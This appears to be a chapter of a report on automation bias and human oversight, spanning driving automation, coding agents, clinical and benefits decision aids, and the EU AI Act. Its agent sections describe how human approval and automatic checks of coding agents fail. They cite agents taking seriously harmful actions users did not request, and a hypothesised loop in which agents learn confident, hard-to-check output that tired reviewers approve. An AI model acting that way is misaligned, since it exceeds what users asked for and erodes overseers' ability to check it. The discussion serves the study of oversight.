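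In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision when they were supervising the automation than when they were driving. Most of them acted in advance of a hazard when driving manually.

### When the automation fails silently

If drivers react late because they are only watching, giving them part of the steering should help. George and colleagues tested this in the simulator experiment that compared shared and traded steering. They were interested in meaningful human control, the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned and that at least one person should be answerable for what it does.

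The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. Each made four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in which they took over by applying enough force to the wheel. On all eight drives, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without giving any warning, as if it had not detected the motorcycle.

Drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often and used less force under shared control than under traded control. The difference in reaction time was large compared with the usual variation between drives, but a reaction was defined differently in the two arrangements. Drivers had to take over to count as reacting under traded control, whereas under shared control they only had to apply force against the motor's, so someone who was just holding the wheel firmly may have counted. The number of interventions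 has the same weakness.

How close each driver came to hitting the motorcyclist is a fairer comparison, because George and colleagues measured it the same way for both arrangements. Shared control still had an advantage, but it was much smaller and less certain. They call their results preliminary and note that neither arrangement was the best of its kind. Their traded control, for example, had no audible warnings.

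The experiment also left out the long idle stretches that make Level 2 driving difficult. Each drive lasted less than two minutes and included a failure, and the drivers knew that the automation might cause a collision. By contrast, drivers in the test-track experiments had half an hour to learn to trust their car.

Drivers' feelings were a poor guide to how well they were supervising. They felt about equally responsible under both arrangements. They also felt more in control on the drives where they reacted later, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. This may be because late reactions require bigger corrections, which people notice more.

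### The US regulator and driver engagement

In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found a similar mismatch, a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations of Autopilot and its true capabilities (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* adds that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

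Tesla recalled every US vehicle with Autopilot in December 2023. By January 2026 it had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers pay attention. When NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, according to its *RQ24009 Open Resume*.

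Regulators are also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 NHTSA extended its investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to a stage that usually comes before a possible recall (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). In June it began investigating a fatal crash in Texas in which a Tesla, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house. By then the agency had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such crashes since 2016 (The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026)). In September a Democratic member of Congress was still urging NHTSA to act on misuse of both systems (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)).

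Crash investigations can't show how often poor supervision leads to a crash, or whether the same drivers would have crashed without the automation. They also cover different failures. An alarm can wake a sleeping driver, but the drivers who crashed on the test track were awake and looking ahead.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that writes code works in many small steps, such as reading a file, running a command or changing a line. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve each action. The agent waits for an answer, so the user can take an hour to check a request without causing an accident.

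Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. However, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Neither figure measures how carefully people check. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users don't accept everything an agent offers. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, and a plan leaves more to disagree about than a command to list the files in a folder.

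A planted error is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary request on the screen was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals give this breakdown:

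| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Six commands are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that people are less likely to notice the errors that the automatic check misses, which are the ones where a second reviewer would be most useful.

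The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most requests for approval with its automatic check. Willison (2026), a blogger who commented on the article, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from malicious instructions.

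Harmful actions can also get through in real use, even when a person is there to approve them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which method to use, so their projects may have differed, and an AI model judged the harm.

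### A hundred decisions without a deadline

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the difference. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

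A large number of approval requests can have much the same effect as a deadline, as a long list of scans can for a radiologist. If a programmer gets 200 requests a day, spending 30 seconds on each would take 100 minutes. Unlike the luggage screener, the programmer could stop at any time, but would lose the speed that made the agent worth using.

Careful checking may not even seem worthwhile. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, this programmer will see one about every 50 working days. Spending 30 seconds on every request would take about 83 hours for each dangerous command caught, even if the check never fails. If a check should prevent more loss than it causes, this makes sense only when a dangerous command would do more damage than losing 83 hours of work. By that rule, clicking through would be reasonable for someone building a personal website, but reckless for someone with access to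 a hospital's records.

The number of requests explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have formed a habit of clicking through requests in earlier work, and others may not have recognised the danger. Sending fewer requests would not by itself fix either problem, just as removing the time limit did not stop people from following a chatbot's wrong answers.

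### Letting the agent run

Many users stop approving individual actions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had run 750 did so in over 40%.

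Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the numbers have other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent longer tasks, so more can go wrong in each turn. If their turns contained three times as many actions, a rise from 5% to 9% per turn would be a 40% fall per action. People who go on to use the product 750 times may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.

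Interruptions aren't always a sign of careful supervision either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Measuring how well people supervise would also require knowing how many turns needed an interruption and didn't get one.

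Human supervision seems to be less common on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own products, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. They also don't measure whether the person involved understood what the agent was doing.

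Nearly half of the actions in the API sample were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The figures are therefore weak evidence about office workers whose agents file invoices or answer customers. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal memo may take as much expertise as writing it.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

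Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer": current agents weaken the abilities their users need to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone who asks an agent to build a web page wants the page finished, but must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, explanations, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so users develop "approval fatigue" and take shortcuts. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users who study a plan carefully and then approve every step are also relying on the plan to predict what the agent will do.

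The second part of the argument is Bainbridge's old point that skill fades without use. With AI agents, though, the person approving the work is often the one who would otherwise have done it, and beginners may never learn to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Even if nobody intended it, later versions would then produce output that is harder to check, and approvals would become even less informative.

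The results from Anthropic's testers fit the claim about fatigue well, but the claim about skill rests partly on developers' own accounts and on research into other uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such research suggests that people who stop doing a task may get worse at it, but it doesn't show that supervising an agent has the same effect, since a programmer who reads an agent's code closely may learn from it. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk, not as something they have observed.

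They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough while agents keep changing. In their view, better explanations and logs would help only if users still had the attention and knowledge to use them.

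### Stepping in only when needed

Anthropic responds to such worries by arguing that good oversight requires users to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if people accept this view, but the argument is sound within limits. A senior engineer does not approve every line a colleague types. A user with twenty minutes a day could spend six seconds on each of 200 requests or two minutes on each of ten important decisions, and the second is probably the better use of the time.

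Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people who step back will still notice when they are needed. Someone who lets an agent run for 40 minutes is out of the loop in Endsley and Kiris's sense, and may need time to work out what it has done. Unlike a driver, this person can usually stop the agent and take that time. But they must first realise that something is wrong, which the drivers on the test track failed to do even with the obstacle in view.

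*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, recommends measuring whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, instead of checking that an approval button exists. By that standard, clicking the button is weak evidence that someone is supervising an agent, as keeping hands on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is supervising a self-steering car.

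Stepping in later also works only if the user can undo the damage. Software developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but nobody can take back an email to a customer. In Anthropic's API sample, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, someone whose agent takes 200 actions a day would have one or two irreversible ones. If the agent asked for approval before every action, the requests for those one or two would be mixed in with about 198 others that matter much less.

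## What helps people use the time they have

Someone with time to check an aid's advice may skip the check because it takes effort, because seeing the aid's answer has removed their doubt, or because they trust the aid more than its record justifies. Remedies for automation bias address one or more of these causes. Most remedies also make people slower or more sceptical, which does harm when the aid is usually right.

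### The price of scepticism

The experiment with CORA, the medical system that cited its sources, shows how much people can lose by rejecting an aid's correct advice. In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the physician's first answer was wrong. In another 48, the reverse was true, and physicians switched to CORA's wrong answer in 17 of them. A warning that prevented all 17 errors would not have increased the total number of right answers if it had also led physicians to reject CORA's right answer in 17 more of the 171 decisions, or one in ten.

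For yes/no cases in which the person and the aid make independent errors, the break-even point is

A(1 − H) / ((1 − A)H)

where A is the chance that the aid is right and H is the chance that the person would be right alone. The top line is the share of cases that only the aid gets right, and the bottom line is the share that only the person gets right. For every percentage point that a remedy takes off people's acceptance of right advice when they disagree with the aid, it has to take more than this number of points off their acceptance of wrong advice.

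If the person is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, the break-even figure is 2.25. If the aid is right 98% of the time, the figure is 12.25, so a remedy used with a very good aid has to be extremely selective. The figure falls when wrongly accepting advice does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. If it does ten times as much harm, 12.25 becomes about 1.2.

### Answering before seeing the advice

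A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the aid's answer has to look at the case at least once and can't use it as a starting point. Showing the advice first can shorten the search for evidence, as it did in the luggage experiment when a bag contained no weapon. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested judging before seeing the advice, using simulated criminal cases.

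Participants read a description of a crime and several witness testimonies, which either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could confirm its rating or change it to high, medium or low. One group gave their own judgement before they saw the rating, and the other group gave theirs afterwards.

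In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases, and in the last one the AI contradicted the testimonies. Of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's rating, 49 (66%) gave the verdict that the testimonies supported. Of the 76 who saw the AI's wrong rating first, 28 (37%) did. Because the first group had not yet seen the wrong rating, the difference measures the harm that the rating did, and is only weak evidence about whether judging first protects people from it.

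The better test is what people did with the wrong rating in front of them. Agudo and colleagues report how many were right and how many accepted the AI's rating, which leaves the rest in the middle:

| Response to the AI's wrong rating | Judged first | Saw the rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the verdict the testimonies supported | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Chose "medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
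| Accepted the AI's rating | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

Among the people who judged first, the number with the right verdict fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the AI's rating. They were still slightly more accurate than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group accepted the AI's wrong rating outright, but many chose "medium" instead, so counting only acceptances would miss much of the harm.

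The participants had some reason to become less sure and choose "medium". They did not know how accurate the AI was, and it had agreed with the witnesses in both earlier cases.

The second experiment gave its 260 participants more cases than the first, nine each, and made them easier by using only clear testimonies. The AI was wrong in three of the nine. When the testimonies in those cases pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at an average of 18 out of 100 if they had not seen the AI's rating and 28 if they had. When the testimonies pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 without the rating and 71 with it. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three cases. Judging first had no detectable benefit, even though the evidence was clear and nobody had to hurry.

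These results also leave open whether people who commit to an answer first accept less of the aid's good advice. For cases the AI got right, Agudo and colleagues again compared people's judgements before and after they saw its rating, which measures the value of the advice rather than the effect of answering first. Other evidence suggests that people do accept less good advice after committing to an answer. Cao and colleagues found that people tend to stick to their first responses, and CORA's physicians, who all answered first, rejected its right answer 61 times when their own was wrong.

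Making an estimate before seeing the algorithm's can still improve accuracy overall. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then revised their own were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all.

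Public offices usually show the system's answer first. In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and can confirm or change its rating. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't necessarily mean that officials are careless, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high-risk ones. If most prisoners are correctly rated low-risk, officials could check carefully and still agree with nearly every rating.

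Agudo and colleagues propose that the person decide first, use the AI as a second opinion, and send disagreements to an auditor or a committee. Their participants went wrong when they had to choose alone between their own answer and the AI's, and this procedure gives that choice to someone else. But it would add a lot of review work. If a person is right in 80% of yes/no cases, an aid is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, they would disagree in 26% of cases, all of which would need review.

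### Making people think before they accept

Asking for an answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. An AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

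People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with two ordinary displays that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some with every design. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those ratings matter more in a hospital than in a laboratory, because a hospital can choose a competing product and its staff will look for a way around a screen that annoys them.

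Buçinca and colleagues found that the designs helped people more, on average, if they had a greater "need for cognition", which is how motivated a person is to make a mental effort. Forcing may therefore do least for the people most inclined to skip a check, since they can type an answer without thinking it through.

Their main result concerns wrong advice, and a design that made people less likely to accept any advice would also produce it. Suppose that a forcing design lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 10 points and acceptance of right advice by 5. With a break-even figure of 2.25, the design does more harm than good, because 5 × 2.25 is more than 10. It would still look successful in a trial that reported only over-reliance.

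Making people wait helps less than making them think. In the experiments on predicting students' results, a longer wait on the cases where the AI was unsure made almost no difference. Any forced pause is likely to help even less when it is repeated often. A programmer who gets 200 approval requests a day would lose 33 minutes to a ten-second pause before each, and could spend that time without checking anything.

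Jovchevski and colleagues favour tools that interrupt people with something to consider instead of a delay. Their two tools are reflection machines, which prompt users to reconsider, and defeaters, a term from philosophy for information that undermines the reasons for a belief. For the loan officer, a defeater could be a note that the system has seen few applicants with irregular incomes. They expect both tools to reduce automation bias. A well-chosen defeater has the advantage of appearing only when there is something specific to doubt.

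### Explanations that make a check cheaper

Designers often add explanations to help people notice when an AI is wrong, but Buçinca and colleagues note that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance and that some studies suggest they increase it. The researchers think people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients presented in short case notes. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. The explanation made the recommendation more convincing without giving them a way to test it.

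In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, an explanation did help when it was drawn as a route on the maze. A written list of turns contained the same information, but only the drawing made the AI's answer much quicker to check.

Consider the caseworker whose two-minute check was worth only 0.6 minutes (36 seconds) of their time to them personally. An explanation that reads "income above the limit" doesn't shorten the check, so the caseworker still skips it. An explanation that opens the payslip at the disputed figure might cut the check to 30 seconds, which would give the caseworker a reason to do it even if their pay, conscience and workload stayed the same.

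An easy check should also confirm right advice as readily as it exposes wrong advice. Someone who follows the route drawn through a maze and reaches the exit without meeting a wall can accept it with confidence. Of the remedies for reviewers who have time, making advice easy to check has the best prospect of reducing wrong acceptances without reducing right ones.

Explanations help people check an answer only when something on the screen can show whether it is right, and the passages that CORA cited did not always do that. They are also little help with omissions, because a program that has missed a tumour has nothing to highlight. The EDPS says that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases, and may leave people too confident about how it handles unusual ones.

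When people can't check a recommendation directly, a system can still show them which recommendations to doubt. The colour-coded ratings in the trial of behavioural nudges did this, and the physicians who saw them scored higher. We can't tell from one overall score whether these physicians also rejected more good recommendations, or whether the ratings helped more than the accuracy figures shown with them. If the models behind the ratings are wrong in the same way as ChatGPT, the colour will reassure the physician about a bad recommendation.

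### Choosing what to check

Some reviewers would do better to check fewer items. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to review a language model's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

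They felt better about approaches that directed their attention. Some used what they had learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly, and others concentrated on borderline grades. If 20 of the 82 answers are borderline, a reviewer could spend 45 seconds on each of them and have about five seconds for each of the rest. That is probably a better use of 20 minutes if the AI's errors are concentrated near the borderline.

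Faas and colleagues ran design workshops to find out what reviewers need, so their work is better evidence about what motivates reviewers than about how many errors each approach catches. Selective checking is risky because the aid, or the reviewer's idea of the aid, determines which answers get checked properly, so a confident error in an easy answer gets only five seconds of review.

### Accountability, practice with errors and planted cases

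Holding people accountable for accuracy gives them a reason to spend time checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced errors among people using an aid. Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback is also encouraging, because participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

Employers do not always hold people accountable for accuracy, however. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI without that protection. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Holding them more accountable to the same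 company might have made them more careful about its profits. An office that wants accuracy has to examine a sample of decisions where staff agreed with the system, as well as those where they overruled it.

Training about an aid's errors seems to work better when people experience an error than when they only hear about one. In the life-support experiment, seeing the aid fail once helped students more than a warning alone, and planted errors still appeared to mislead the physicians in Pakistan after their course on AI. People also need feedback to learn from experience. The students Jones and colleagues studied became warier of a bad chatbot only when they learned the right answers.

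Seeing an aid make errors can also lead people to trust it too little. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err reject its advice even when it is demonstrably better than they are. A course that shows ten errors in a row by an aid that is right 98% of the time misleads people about how often it fails. A better course would show the kinds of case it fails on, mixed with enough successes to make its overall accuracy clear. A radiologist who learns that a program confuses surgical scars with tumours then has reason to doubt it only where scars are involved.

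Planted test cases bring some of this practice into ordinary work. A manager inserts a known error into the advice, sees whether the reviewer catches it, and withdraws it before it can affect anyone. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands used planted errors to measure how well people supervised a coding agent. Planted errors could also improve supervision by giving reviewers feedback they would otherwise never get and by creating consequences for those who skip checks.

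The benefits office is an example of the second effect. Its aid is wrong in 2% of cases, so a two-minute check saves the caseworker only 0.6 minutes on average. Suppose the office plants errors in another 5% of cases and requires an hour of retraining for each one missed. If a check finds half of them, it saves the caseworker a further 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average. The total saving is then 2.1 minutes, slightly more than the two minutes the check takes.

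The scheme has drawbacks. Reviewers spend time on cases that aren't real and may learn to recognise them. They also see errors more than three times as often as the aid makes them, so they may become too suspicious of good advice. An office could count how often reviewers wrongly overrule the aid in cases where the office knows the answer, though planting cases with correct advice would not solve the problem. Judging an individual reviewer also takes many cases. At a planting rate of 5%, it takes 400 cases to plant 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of those 20.

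### Four premises behind a duty of human review

Legislators often require a person to review what a high-risk system produces. As a way of preventing errors, this rests on an argument with four premises:

- The reviewer has the authority to overrule the system.
- The reviewer has enough time.
- The reviewer can tell when the system is wrong.
- The reviewer will act on that knowledge.

The review stops errors before they harm anyone if all four premises are true, but not if any of them is false. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer has real authority in 95% of the cases where the system errs, has enough time in 80% of those, notices the error in half of the cases that remain, and acts on 90% of the errors noticed. The review then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 34% of the errors. Perfect authority would raise this only to 36%, while noticing 80% of errors instead of half would raise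 it to 55%, so it matters which premise a law strengthens.

Sterz and colleagues propose a similar set of conditions in a 2024 paper that both Faas and colleagues and the EDPS use. An effective overseer needs causal power (a means of intervening), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (which fatigue can remove) and fitting intentions. The EDPS adds that an organisation must provide enough time, which Sterz and colleagues don't list as a separate condition. It observes that a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

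### Article 14 and when it applies

The best-known duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), which requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article names as automation bias.

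The article requires checking, rather than only enabling it, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each miss half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss a quarter. They will probably miss more than that, because both are looking at the same pair of similar faces.

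Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two starting dates. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and public services, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027. For products and safety components under the EU safety laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. The benefits caseworker's aid would usually fall under the first date and the radiologist's program under the second.

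Systems already on the market or in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from early 2027 without ever meeting the requirements of Article 14. The European Union also softened a separate duty on companies, which once had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI and now have to take measures to support its development.

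### What the Act leaves unclear

Article 14 of the AI Act refers to awareness of automation bias, but a person can be aware of the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that, because the article requires oversight to be effective, it should be read as requiring providers to take measures that make the bias less likely.

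Even on that reading, the duty falls partly on the wrong party. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer, the hospital or office that uses the system, controls workload, staffing and incentives. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias or time to review, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article could plausibly be read to include a duty to address the bias, and a court could perhaps treat time as part of "support", but a caseworker with four minutes for each file can't point to a rule that guarantees more time.

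Proving a breach would be difficult too, because it usually takes many decisions to establish that a reviewer was biased, and one bad decision is rarely enough. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who might examine what reviewers knew about the bias or use time stamps to see how long they spent on each decision. Time stamps can reveal a review that took only three seconds, but a reviewer who took three minutes may not have been thinking about the decision either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias.

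Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to measure the reviewer against. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, but one more woman on the list would have made the two rates equal. A reviewer who approves the list may have deferred to the system, or may have looked at the candidates and found the selection fair.

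Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. This omission may also lead designers to encourage too much distrust. A provider could, for example, try to comply by filling the screen with doubts about the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors more readily than errors that shift power to machines. That choice about autonomy is defensible, but it would harm patients whenever a doctor overruled a better diagnosis from the system.

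The most awkward gap is in the rules for which systems count as high-risk. A provider can judge its own system exempt if, among other conditions, it isn't meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. The exemption is based on the assumption that people who have already reached a judgement are fairly safe from the system's influence. But in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people completed their assessments before they saw the AI's wrong rating, and the number of correct verdicts then fell by a third.

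Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI and should cover biases other than automation bias. The rules could then change as evidence about remedies accumulates. The standards are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for amending the Act.

### What law can secure and what depends on design

| Premise | What a rule can require | What the rule can't supply |
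|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | A formal power to overrule and a working means of doing so | Managers who accept it when staff use the power |
| **Time** | A limit on caseloads or a minimum time for review | A reason to spend the time on checking |
| **Ability to tell** | Qualifications, training and figures on the system's accuracy | Evidence independent of the system, in a form that is quick to check |
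| **Willingness to act** | Protection for staff who overrule, and penalties for ignoring errors | Targets and feedback that make a careful decision worthwhile |

Formal authority to overrule a decision aid can mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the algorithm's classification, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

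Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used a program to compare welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and issue debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for how many to issue, which made staff less willing to check. More time for each notice would have helped only if the targets had changed as well.

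The law can sometimes take account of a human reviewer's actual influence on a decision, not just their formal power to change it. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's decision was decisively based on an automated score. If it was, the decision could count as automated under the data protection regulation, even though a person at the bank had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions in this sense. The test is useful because it takes account of what the reviewer contributed. But agreement alone shouldn't be treated as proof that the reviewer contributed nothing, since someone who agrees with an excellent system in every case may have examined each one.

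### Does human review legitimise bad systems?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that if people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to do so gives false reassurance and lets governments adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise justify. Agudo and colleagues cite Green's point that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate can be harder than making a prediction oneself.

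IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch them. Many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they assume a person will find what the tests missed.

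Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit needs a person to appeal to, a person who must answer for the decision, and some assurance that a human has considered their situation. Faas and colleagues likewise give accountability and preserving human judgement as ethical reasons for oversight, separate from its practical value.

The reply is strongest for appeals. A claimant who disputes a debt brings payslips that the system never had, so the official hearing the appeal can recognize an error much more easily than one who reviewed only the system's data. The official also starts with a specific reason for doubt. But an appeal helps only people who know they can make one and have the energy to do so, and it comes after the debt notice has arrived. It also doesn't require a person to approve every notice beforehand.

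Having a human reviewer doesn't necessarily make a decision accountable. Agudo and colleagues observe that people tend to credit the algorithm when a system works and blame the human reviewer when it fails. A caseworker who had four minutes and no independent evidence may be easy to blame, but blaming them protects the managers who arranged the work. Human review also does nothing for a claimant's dignity if the reviewer signs the decision without opening the file.

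These purposes justify making sure that people affected by a system can reach a person, but they don't answer Green's objection to using that person as proof that the system is safe. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and then submit both for democratic approval.

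An agency can get such evidence by testing its reviewers with planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias might be the gold standard, though they expect legislators to be reluctant to pay for it. If 20 reviewers with similar abilities each received 20 planted errors, the agency could estimate the share they catch to within about five percentage points. The test would need to use the agency's normal caseload and targets, since people who catch errors in a quiet training room may miss them when other cases are waiting.
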